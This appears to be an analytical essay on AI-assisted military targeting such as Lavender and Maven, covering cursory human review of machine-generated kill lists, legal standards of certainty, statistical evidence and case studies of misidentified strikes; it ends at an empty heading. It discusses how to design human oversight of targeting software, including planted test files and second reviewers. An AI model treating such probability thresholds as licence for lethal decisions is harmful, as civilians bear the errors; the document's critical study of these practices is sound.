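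According to B., officers checked less once the system seemed to be right most of the time. He defended the change, saying that everyone there had lost people on October 7 and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

The military replies that its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently, in a statement published in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). Opinio Juris considers the two sides' accounts partly compatible. A directive can require an independent examination while officers in one unit listen for a man's voice, and the military hasn't published records showing how often each happened.

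Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. The shortest vetting time in that investigation is three minutes, which casts doubt on 20 seconds as a general rule. But the investigation also describes checks that confirmed only that the target was male, which supports B.'s account of what officers checked.

B. knew that he was adding nothing, and the procedure did not require him to do more, so automation bias is probably the wrong name for what he described. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not with a biased operator. Legal and military experts told +972 Magazine much the same about Gaza, blaming deliberate human decisions. Training B. to be more sceptical would have changed little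 unless his superiors had also let him act on his doubts.

### Why a male voice is no evidence

Practically all the fighters are men, and so are all male civilians. The likelihood ratio of the check between the two is therefore

P(male voice | fighter) / P(male voice | male civilian) = 1 / 1 = 1

and multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged. The check can catch a phone that a fighter has given to his wife. But most of Lavender's mistakes, by B.'s account, involved phones passed to male relatives or other men, and a male voice clears them all, except perhaps a young son's. It also clears the male police officers, rescue workers and namesakes whom Lavender reportedly flagged.

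Suppose a list of 1,000 people contains 900 fighters, 90 civilian men and 10 women. The table compares B.'s check with an invented one, in which an analyst looks for signs that the phone has changed hands and for a second source on the man's role. Suppose also that 95 per cent of fighters and 30 per cent of wrongly listed people pass the invented check.

| Check | Fighters left | Wrong names left | Share of names that are wrong |
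|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Male voice | 900 | 90 | 9.1% |
| Phone history and second source | 855 | 30 | 3.4% |

The better check loses 45 real fighters, which is a military cost. The voice check loses none because it hardly tests anything.

### Was there time?

An officer who defended the practice told +972 that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". The Conversation cites a similar claim in Middle East Eye, where an Israeli intelligence source called human review of every target "not feasible at all".

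Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or roughly two hours each for 100 analysts. At an hour per name, the same analysts would need about 31 days, working 12 hours a day. Based on B.'s figures, the review seems to have taken up little of his day, since even 60 names at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes.

The military could start striking before it had reviewed the whole list, because it only had to review the names it was about to attack. On 2 November 2023 it announced that the Gospel system had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or about 440 a day since the war began. Reviewing each for an hour would have taken 37 analysts working 12-hour shifts. The Israeli historian Adam Raz calculated that at its height the bombing hit about two targets a minute. At that rate, an hour's review of each target would require 120 people working at any moment, or 240 across two shifts.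 The Washington Post put the target centre's staff at about 300.

Since those soldiers also had other work, spending an hour on every target would have been very hard to sustain at the peak, but it looks feasible on an average day. The officer who said there was no time also gave a reason based on priorities, saying that "you don't want to invest manpower and time" in a junior militant. If one name in ten is wrong and an hour's review catches half the errors, it takes analysts 20 hours on average to find each wrongly listed person and remove them from the list.

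### Making the review work

Official texts mostly address over-reliance on AI through awareness and training. The EU's AI Act, quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), says overseers should "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system, but the Act exempts military systems. A declaration on military AI that nearly 60 states had endorsed by October 2024 calls for training to reduce automation bias. Expertise alone doesn't seem to prevent over-reliance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

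Experiments on other remedies have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which an intervention improved people's reliance on AI, five in which the intervention made reliance worse, and six with no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices, so even the interventions that worked may not help intelligence officers.

One proposal is to have the reviewer judge the evidence before seeing the score. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes as deliberate friction that makes people engage more critically with AI output. Yet Holbrook's participants did judge first, and most still deferred to the machine. An early judgement is more useful if the agency records it and then lets the reviewer use the score to cancel a strike but not to approve one. The agency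 would miss more real targets under this rule. The rule also works only if the reviewer doesn't already know the machine's answer. A reviewer whose queue contains only people Lavender has flagged does know it, so the agency would have to mix in files that the software did not flag.

An agency could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Supervisors would add files on people they know to be civilians, block those files from ever reaching a strike list, and count how many the reviewers approve. Airport security does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

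The planted files must resemble real misidentifications, such as those of brothers, police officers and men with second-hand phones. B.'s check would have approved almost all of these files, and his superiors would have found that out within a day. Showing that a reviewer is reliable takes longer, because one who rejects all 50 planted files could still have a true rate of wrong approvals as high as about 6 per cent.

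A second reviewer could be asked to show that the identification is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs push people to verify an output independently, and that complicated explanations can increase misplaced trust. Israeli military intelligence has had a devil's advocate unit since the 1973 war, but it challenges broad assessments, not names on a list. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that someone playing a dissenter stimulates less thought than someone who really disagrees. The second reviewer should therefore have access to other sources and not know what the first one decided. If both read the same file and it contains a wrong phone number, they will probably make the same mistake.

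Limits on the number of names per shift have a precedent in medicine. American rules allow a laboratory worker to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, because tired people miss cancers. At an hour per name, a targeting analyst would review about 12 in a 12-hour shift. No published experiment shows how many targeting errors such a limit would prevent. The limit would have to bind the commanders who demand more targets as well as the analysts, and it would achieve nothing if analysts spent the whole hour checking only that the voice was male.

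## How certain an attacker must be

Reviewers are rarely certain about a name, however long they spend on it. The law of war permits an attack despite some remaining doubt, but no treaty sets a numerical limit on that doubt.

### Doubt and verification

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat him as one. Article 52(3) applies a similar presumption to schools, houses and other places that civilians normally use. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object.

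Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, stress in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023) that the first two rules apply only when there is doubt. A planner who reads "naval base" in a database he trusts has no doubt about the school in Minab, so the presumption does not protect the pupils. Software that gives confident answers can therefore weaken the presumption even if nobody decides to ignore it. The planner still has a duty to verify, and he breaches it if he could have checked the entry but didn't.

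Human Rights Watch objects that a tool like Lavender reverses the legal presumption that people are civilians, because it rates them as possible targets. This objection is serious if a score alone puts someone on an attack list, but weaker if the score only leads an analyst to open a file, since the Protocol does not forbid an army to suspect people.

States that have joined the Protocol disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack. According to Nasu and Watts, Britain applies the rule only to "substantial doubt", while Norway's manual weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It held that soldiers must not attack a person when it is unreasonable to believe, on the information they have, that he is a combatant.

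States generally interpret "feasible" as whatever is practicable in the circumstances, so a unit with a week to prepare a strike must do more checks than a unit under fire.

### States outside the Protocol

The Protocol has 177 parties, but not the United States, Israel or Iran. Customary law, which comes from what states generally do and accept as binding, still applies to those three states. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts the duty to verify as customary law in every kind of armed conflict, including wars against armed groups. The presumption of civilian status is less settled. Nasu and Watts point out that the ICRC, in its study of customary law, left the presumption out of the formal rules and only expressed sympathy for it in the commentary.

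Until 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* held that "no presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects", although it forbade attacks based on mere speculation. It argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than combat allows and would reward fighters who hide among civilians.

In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position and required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. A footnote states that this does not bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat. According to the announcement published in Just Security, *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. The Pentagon insisted that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

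Nasu and Watts complain that the new text goes further than the Protocol because it doesn't limit the presumption to cases of doubt. Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, by another military lawyer, objects that the manual lacks a precise standard for overcoming the presumption. The second complaint matters more for machine identification. A flag that is right one time in four still "indicates" something, and a hurried officer could decide that is enough to overcome the presumption.

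### Near certainty

American presidents have added stricter rules for strikes on suspected terrorists as a matter of policy. In 2013 Barack Obama approved rules for lethal force outside areas of active hostilities. The White House's public summary, *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force*, required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be hurt. It also stated that men of military age near a target are not automatically combatants. The fuller *Presidential Policy Guidance* required near certainty that the person was "in fact the lawful target" and was at the place of the attack. That requirement covers the claims about identity, status and location in K.'s file.

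Donald Trump replaced this guidance in 2017 with the *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*. Joe Biden issued his own version, the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, in October 2022. Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026).

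| Policy | Certainty about the target | Certainty that non-combatants will be unharmed |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Near certainty that he is the lawful target and is at the place | Near certainty |
| Trump, 2017, and again since January 2025 | Censors removed the standard for his presence from the public text | Near certainty, but agencies can propose variations |
| Biden, 2022 | Near certainty that he belongs to a listed terrorist group | Near certainty, but the president can approve variations |

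Common Dreams (2021) quotes an account of the first Trump administration's rules, which kept the requirement of "near certainty" that women and children would not be harmed but required only "reasonable certainty" for civilian men. The difference matters because targeting software is more likely to mistake men for fighters than women or children. In early 2025 CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that the new administration had loosened the limits on commanders and widened the range of people they could target. Hegseth shared the story with the comment "Correct."

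None of the published texts gives a number for near certainty or adopts the percentages that American intelligence analysts attach to such terms. The rules concern terrorist targets, so they were not written for a war against a state such as Iran.

Dropping the policy may change less than it appears to. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* argues that the law of war may require almost as much certainty as the policy did in the situations it covered. This is plausible because an attacker far from any battlefield usually has time to check, and most people around the target are civilians.

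### Fighters, members and supporters

A soldier in a regular army is a lawful target because of his status under his own country's law. New York University's Reiss Center on Law and Security notes that an armed group has no equivalent legal register. States therefore have to look at other things, such as what a person does for the group.

Under the ICRC's guidance on helpers and former fighters, as *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) summarises it, an attacker may target a person who has a "continuous combat function" in an organised armed group at any time until he leaves it. An attacker may target a person without that function only while he takes a direct part in the fighting. Party members, voters and teachers on a Hamas-run ministry's payroll have no such function and take no part in the fighting. Killing them does not weaken the armed wing's ability to fight, and weakening that ability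 is the only justification for targeting its members.

The US uses the wider test of whether someone is "formally or functionally" a member of the group. The two tests can produce different results for a full-time cook for the armed wing. Under the ICRC's approach he is a civilian, but an army's uniformed cook is a lawful target, and critics of the ICRC think it unfair to protect one and not the other. But even under the US test, the group must be an armed one, so a program trained to find anybody affiliated with a political movement is not applying either test.

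### Honest mistakes and careless ones

An attacker who kills a civilian does not violate the law of war if he took feasible precautions and honestly and reasonably believed that the person was a fighter. Courts judge him by what he knew at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him, but the judges accepted that he had believed this based on the information he had.

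The defence of honest mistake can cover grave errors. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Analysts had followed his car for hours and mistaken him for a member of Islamic State. The Air Force's inspector general called it an honest mistake and found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

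A mistake that is honest but unreasonable is harder to classify. The International Criminal Court's statute makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, and a mistake about the facts is a defence if it removes that intent. On the usual reading, even a careless mistake can remove it. The judges in Galić's case interpreted the crime more broadly, to include recklessness but not negligence. An officer who failed to open a recording will therefore probably escape conviction, unless he knew there was a serious risk that he had the wrong man and went ahead anyway.

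Military discipline covers some of the cases that criminal law doesn't. In October 2015 an American gunship crew killed 42 people in an attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which they had mistaken for a Taliban-held building. The US military concluded that some of its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because they had not known it was a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges.

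The state is responsible for an unlawful attack by its forces and owes reparation, even if nobody intended to hit civilians. This is the clearest answer to who is liable, but it usually depends on the state admitting what happened, which the US has not done for Minab.

Holding superiors responsible is more complicated when many people share a decision. A commander can be guilty of his subordinates' crimes if he failed to prevent them. But a junior officer who honestly trusted the list he was given may have committed no crime. Prosecutors would then have to base their case on the commander's own decision to use the list. Emelie Andersin, a researcher at Leiden University, makes this kind of argument in *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, published in Articles of War. She writes that if Israeli personnel knew that Lavender marked civilians and had no mechanism for detecting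 the mistakes, continuing to use it was unlawful where civilian deaths were foreseeable.

Knowing that a source is sometimes wrong can't be enough by itself, because every informant and every camera is sometimes wrong. The case against the commander is much stronger if he turned down a feasible check. Written warnings are useful evidence. According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program* (2026), leaders at US Central Command warned in early 2025 that cutting civilian protection staff would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification", and Hegseth cut them anyway. The warning doesn't show that the cuts caused any particular death, but it would make later misidentifications hard to describe as unforeseeable.

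### Turning the standard into a number

Norway's approach, which weighs doubt against the consequences of holding back, has a simple mathematical form. In 1968 the American legal scholar John Kaplan used the same reasoning to work out how sure a jury should be before convicting.

Let p be the probability that the man in the house is a fighter, B the benefit of killing a fighter and C the harm of killing an innocent person. Not attacking counts as zero. The expected benefit of a strike is pB and the expected harm is (1 − p)C, so the attacker should strike only if

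pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that killing K., who is about to fire rockets at a town, would save five lives on average, while killing a junior member asleep at home would save a tenth of a life. In the table, killing an innocent person counts first the same as failing to save one, and then ten times as much. All the values are invented.

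| Target | B | C | Certainty required |
|---|---|---|---|
| K., about to fire | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| Junior member at home | 0.1 | 1 | 91% |
| K., about to fire | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| Junior member at home | 0.1 | 10 | 99% |

The formula explains why one fixed percentage would be a poor rule. Soldiers facing an imminent attack can reasonably act on less certainty than an analyst working through a list of names. The formula also shows that the 90 per cent accuracy reported for Lavender would be too low to justify attacking the junior member under either set of values.

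The first row is hard to accept because it would allow an attacker to kill a man who is 80 per cent likely to be innocent, if enough lives are at stake. Anyone who rejects that has to give C much more weight, as in the third row, or deny that an innocent man's life can be traded off in this way at all.

### Objections to the formula

The side that wants to attack supplies the numbers, and nobody can estimate the value of one junior fighter's death precisely enough to distinguish 0.1 lives saved from 0.2. If a planner decides that killing a junior member saves 0.2 lives instead of 0.1, the required certainty drops from 91 to 83 per cent, and a list that is 90 per cent accurate passes the test instead of failing it.

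Bystanders are missing altogether. A strike on a house kills them whether or not the software has found the right man. If their expected deaths amount to a harm D, the attacker should strike only if pB − (1 − p)C − D is above zero, which means

p > (C + D) / (B + C)

With C back at 1 and two bystanders expected to die, the certainty required for K. rises from 17 to 50 per cent. For the junior member the formula gives 273 per cent, so even a certain identification could not justify the strike. The same is true whenever D is larger than B. The formula differs from the legal test of proportionality, which is whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Armies don't measure that advantage only in lives saved. But if the target has been misidentified, there is no military advantage to weigh against the bystanders' deaths.

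The formula also compares only attacking and not attacking, when there is often time for another check. With the more generous value of 0.2 lives for the junior member, C at 1, no bystanders and a list that is 90 per cent right, striking at once gains 0.18 lives per name and loses 0.10, a net gain of 0.08. If the attacker first runs a check that confirms as targets 95 per cent of the fighters and 30 per cent of the wrongly listed people, the gain is 0.171 and the loss 0.03. The net gain is then 0.141, about three-quarters more. An attacker can therefore meet the threshold and still be wrong to strike before checking. The duty to verify in Article 57 covers this case, so meeting the threshold cannot replace it.

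Adil Haque, a legal scholar at Rutgers University, objects to relying on balancing alone. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012) and his book *Law and Morality at War* (2017), he argues that killing a civilian is much worse than failing to prevent a death. He concludes that soldiers must reasonably believe a person is a legitimate target before killing him, however much they might gain, and must be more certain than that when less is at stake. They should also accept some risk to themselves to find out who he is. This minimum would rule out the 17 per cent in the table.

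Soldiers take a real risk when they have to approach a man to see whether he is armed, but an analyst in an office who could listen to a recording faces hardly any.

### "Statistically it's fine"

The officer who told +972 Magazine that mistakes "were treated statistically" also explained why this seemed acceptable. Even if you didn't know that the machine was right, he said, "you know that statistically it's fine. So you go for it." Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

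1. About 90 per cent of the people on the list are militants.
2. An officer who knows nothing else about a man on the list should therefore think it 90 per cent likely that he is a militant.
3. Militants are lawful targets.
4. It is permissible to attack anyone who is 90 per cent likely to be a lawful target.

It follows that each strike on the list is permissible. The officer has already accepted that ten strikes in every hundred will hit the wrong man, so a critic cannot refute the conclusion by pointing this out and has to reject one of the premises.

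The first is doubtful, given how few members the armed groups probably had. The third is false for anyone listed as a militant because he works for the police or civil defence. The second is true only of a person picked at random from the list as it was when sampled, and doesn't hold for names that officers added later by lowering the threshold. It also depends on the officer knowing nothing else, when he could often have known more. If the call is stored in the same system and he chooses not to play it, his ignorance can hardly excuse him.

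The fourth premise would be doubtful even if the other three were true. It leaves out bystanders and the duty to verify, and it assumes that a high enough percentage always justifies acting against an individual. Legal philosophers have debated that assumption since the 1970s.

### The gatecrashers and the prison yard

L. Jonathan Cohen, an Oxford philosopher, imagined a rodeo in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). There are 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid to get in. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can prove that he paid. They sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. The probability that he got in without paying is 50.1 per cent, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than false. If that figure were enough, the organisers could sue all 1,000 people and win every case, although they know that 499 of them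 paid.

Raising the threshold above 50.1 per cent would not solve the problem, as a hypothetical case published in 1979 by Charles Nesson, a Harvard law professor, shows. A distant witness sees 25 identically dressed prisoners in a yard with a guard. One prisoner breaks away and hides, and the other 24 kill the guard. The witness can't tell which man hid. If the prosecutor charges one of the 25 at random, the probability of guilt is 96 per cent, higher than the figure for Lavender. Most lawyers think that a court should still acquit him, because none of the evidence is about what he did.

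The analogy with war is imperfect because a court punishes people for past acts and can wait for better evidence, while an army is trying to prevent the next attack. If 24 of the 25 prisoners were advancing on a second guard, and a marksman in the tower couldn't see which one was holding back, many people would let him shoot, even though his evidence about each man is no better than the prosecutor's. The prison yard example is therefore a weak objection to striking a rocket crew about to fire, but a much stronger one to bombing a man at home because he is on a list.

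### What the statistics lack

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered an explanation in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). The evidence against the prisoner is not sensitive to the truth. If he had been the one who hid, the figure of 24 out of 25 would have been the same, and the prosecutor would have charged him on the same grounds. An eyewitness who says she recognised him could also be mistaken, but if he had been hiding, she probably would not have said it.

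The three then ask why a court should care about sensitivity, since it does not make a conviction more accurate. They answer that if a court convicts people on the yard's statistics, the law gives a prisoner no incentive to hide rather than join the attack, because his chance of punishment is the same either way.

Killing in war isn't a punishment, so the argument doesn't automatically apply. But the law of war relies on a similar incentive, because civilians stay protected as long as they stay out of the fighting. If a young man is put on the list because of his address and the phone numbers of a brother and cousins who belong to an armed group, refusing to join the group makes him no safer. Joining might even make him safer by giving him access to a tunnel.

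### Is all evidence statistical?

One reply is that evidence from eyewitnesses and informants is no different. Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), argues that supposedly individual evidence also rests on generalisations. A court trusts a witness who saw a face in good light because such witnesses are usually right. Courts also convict on DNA evidence, which is explicitly statistical.

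Schauer is right that all evidence has an error rate, but evidence can be sensitive without being error-free. A DNA match has a high likelihood ratio because an innocent man would very rarely match. In the prison yard case, the figure would be 24 out of 25 whether the accused was guilty or innocent. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the 96 per cent probability of guilt comes entirely from the prior odds.

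A second reply is that soldiers misjudge people too. An army that refuses to act on a list that is 90 per cent right may end up relying on the judgement of a frightened 20-year-old who is right less often. If so, banning the list would kill more innocent people. This is a good reason not to demand more certainty from machines than from soldiers. But it doesn't justify the fourth premise, because soldiers' mistakes don't make it permissible for them to shoot everyone they suspect, and they have the same duty as the analyst to check when they can.

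### Voice matches and resemblance scores

A voice match seems similar to the eyewitness's testimony. The recording is of one man's voice, and if somebody other than K. had been speaking, the software would probably not have matched it to K. A high score for resembling known fighters seems more like the prison yard evidence, because it places a man in a group whose members are mostly fighters.

The difference is one of degree, because a resemblance score also uses facts about the individual, such as where his phone went and whom he called. If a courier had been a shopkeeper instead, he would probably have travelled less and had a lower score. A travelling salesman with a prepaid phone would have scored high whether or not he was a courier. How much a man's role affects his score depends on which features produced it. If he were a civilian, there would probably be no firing orders sent from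 his handset, but his brother would still be a member.

Voice matches lose much of their advantage when the caller could be K.'s brother, or when the agency has searched so many callers that it could expect a stranger to match. And if an analyst believes that K. is still a fighter because of a resemblance score, a perfect voice match will direct the strike to K., but the evidence that he is a fighter will still be statistical.

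For each item in the file, an analyst can ask how likely it would be if the man were a civilian. A male voice, an address in a fighter's building or a place on a list that is right nine times in ten may be just as likely for a civilian as for a fighter, or nobody may have checked. Such evidence can justify opening an investigation, but it is a poor basis for a strike when there is still time to find something better.

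## Whether machines misidentify more often than people do

An army that gives up its targeting software still has to identify its enemies, and the people who do this make mistakes too. Hardly anyone has tested people and software on the same targeting task, so most of the debate relies on individual strikes and on casualty counts compiled for other purposes.

### The case for the machine

People get tired, hold grudges and see what they expect to see. A program scores the thousandth name of a night shift the same way as the first, which is roughly why the officer who used Lavender trusted it more than a grieving soldier. A program can also compare one voice or face with millions of records, which no team of analysts could do by hand.

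Even trained people are poor at matching strangers' faces. In a 2014 study by David White and colleagues, Australian passport officers compared people standing in front of them with photographs, and accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else. In 2018 Jonathon Phillips of NIST and colleagues tested people and programs on 20 difficult pairs of faces. The best program did about as well as trained examiners and far better than students. Combining a program with an examiner worked best.

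Errors in software can also be easier to correct. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed that one of Maven's algorithms did worse when the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. An army can send the improved version to every user at once, rather than retraining analysts one by one, though any error that nobody notices also reaches every user.

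One of the people who built Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson, "The machine can't be worse than a human." Manson's book on the project is the subject of *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). Another team member blamed Google, whose employees had protested against its work on Maven, for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a 2021 strike in Kabul. He claimed that they would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Maven played no part in the strike, so it is a useful baseline for human error.

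### The Kabul strike

In late August 2021, days after an Islamic State bombing at Kabul airport, American analysts in Qatar were sifting through more than 60 pieces of intelligence about another attack. Some of the reports conflicted, but several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, as many as six drones were watching a suspected safe house when a white Corolla stopped there at 8.52 a.m. The driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, had gone there to pick up a laptop. The house was most likely his boss's home.

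Analysts interpreted the rest of his day in light of that stop. They watched men unload jugs at another compound, which was in fact the aid group's headquarters, and later load what were probably water canisters, which the analysts took for explosives. Shortly before 5 p.m. Ahmadi parked in a courtyard. The drone operators scanned it for a few minutes and saw only one other man. The strike commander decided he had "reasonable certainty" that the target was legitimate and that no civilians would be hurt. General Kenneth McKenzie, then the head of Centcom, later said that this "was not a rushed strike", but that his forces had lacked the time to establish Ahmadi's normal pattern of life.

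The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns", according to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*. He also said US forces never tracked the Corolla they should have been looking for. The Corolla is considered the most common car in Afghanistan, so a match on model and colour was weak evidence against any particular driver. Following Ahmadi for eight hours could not correct the mistake as long as analysts took each new stop as confirming the first.

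Software might have helped in the last minutes before the launch. Said told reporters that the video showed a child about two minutes before it, though a viewer could easily miss the child, and finding people in drone footage is one of the things Maven does. But a perfect detector would also have correctly identified a white Corolla, several men and some containers. The fatal mistake was misinterpreting them, and a database that linked the second compound to an American aid group would have been more useful than a better camera. The military could test the Maven team member's claim by running the software on the recorded footage, but it has published no such test.

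### The Misto strike

On 3 May 2023 Centcom announced that it had struck a senior al-Qaeda leader in north-west Syria. Later that month, Slayton (2023) reported in *Pentagon investigating if it killed a civilian instead of an al-Qaeda leader* that relatives and rescuers said the dead man was Lotfi Hassan Misto, 56, a former bricklayer with ten children. Experts noted that al-Qaeda's rivals dominated the area and that no armed group had announced a leader's death. Two Pentagon officials told The Washington Post that they were no longer confident about whom they had killed.

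Centcom published a short summary of its inquiry in May 2024. It admitted that its forces had misidentified the intended target and killed Misto, a civilian, but said the strike had complied with the law of war and its own policies. It kept most details classified, so outsiders can't tell which piece of evidence misled the analysts. People usually count the case as a human error, but the summary doesn't rule out that software contributed.

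The Kabul and Misto strikes show that people can kill the wrong man even when they have drones and some time to watch. An error rate can't be calculated from these cases because nobody has published how many comparable strikes hit the right man.

### What Maven's 60 per cent measured

In the best-known comparison of people and Maven, people were more accurate. Manson reported in Bloomberg in February 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and under 30 per cent in snow. Military Times was still citing roughly 60 per cent for Maven in March 2026.

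The 60 per cent figure is for tanks in images and doesn't show how well software recognises a voice or decides whether a man is a fighter. The report also didn't state how many images the test used or how often Maven reported a tank that wasn't there, so the figure can't be converted into a precision or a false alarm rate.

Earlier figures are lower. Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. The first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent, according to Manson's book as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). Developers have since replaced those models, and there seems to be no newer public test of Maven, so neither side of the debate can fairly use the 60 per cent figure to describe the software in the war with Iran.

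### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Three farm workers were driving home about 300 metres away. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars analysis also published by The Intercept, draws on Manson's book to report that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two of the workers, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm.

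The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation, but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people then treated it as a threat. A count of machine errors would leave out this strike, even though the men might have driven home unnoticed without the software. Better detection can lead to more wrongful deaths if the people who judge the detections don't get better at it too.

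### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven also reached Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before that date and the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the results.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
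| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The third row is calculated by division. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore came from the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 from more deaths per strike.

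Chance could explain the change in the last row, which compares about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) with about 31 of 153 (one in five). With numbers that small, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

American policy also changed in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) said strikes increased because its Somali partners had become more capable and were finding more targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) gives the command's count as 35 strikes in 2017, when Maven arrived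 only near the end of the year, and 47 in 2018.

It's unclear how much the troops used Maven. Kraus, following Manson, writes that special operators in Somalia at first found it useless and disconnected it, then gradually began to use it with a contractor's help. Troops may therefore have used very little AI during part of the "after" period.

Shabibi acknowledges the policy changes and says that working out AI's role in a large sample of cases is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The analysis's main conclusion is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they can't show that Maven caused more misidentifications, because they also count bystanders who died beside a correctly identified fighter. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of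 civilians", but the published reply contains no figures.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024 the US hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on one of its bases in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped find targets for the strikes. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student.

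A Centcom spokesperson told the investigators that an internal inquiry had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. If the military keeps no record of which strikes used AI, finding no indication of its use is weak evidence that this one didn't. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, and none of them examined the technology used to choose the target.

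In a condolence letter to al-Rawi's brother dated January 2025, the Air Force's chief of staff did not mention how al-Rawi died. The family says it has received no compensation from the US. According to his brother, the missile hit a parked car a few metres from al-Rawi. He may therefore have been a bystander, whether or not the strike involved AI, and nothing published shows that anyone mistook him for a fighter.

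The military could easily keep the missing record. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Maven, already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, and the military would only have to copy that notice into the file on each strike.

### Fewer errors per name, more names

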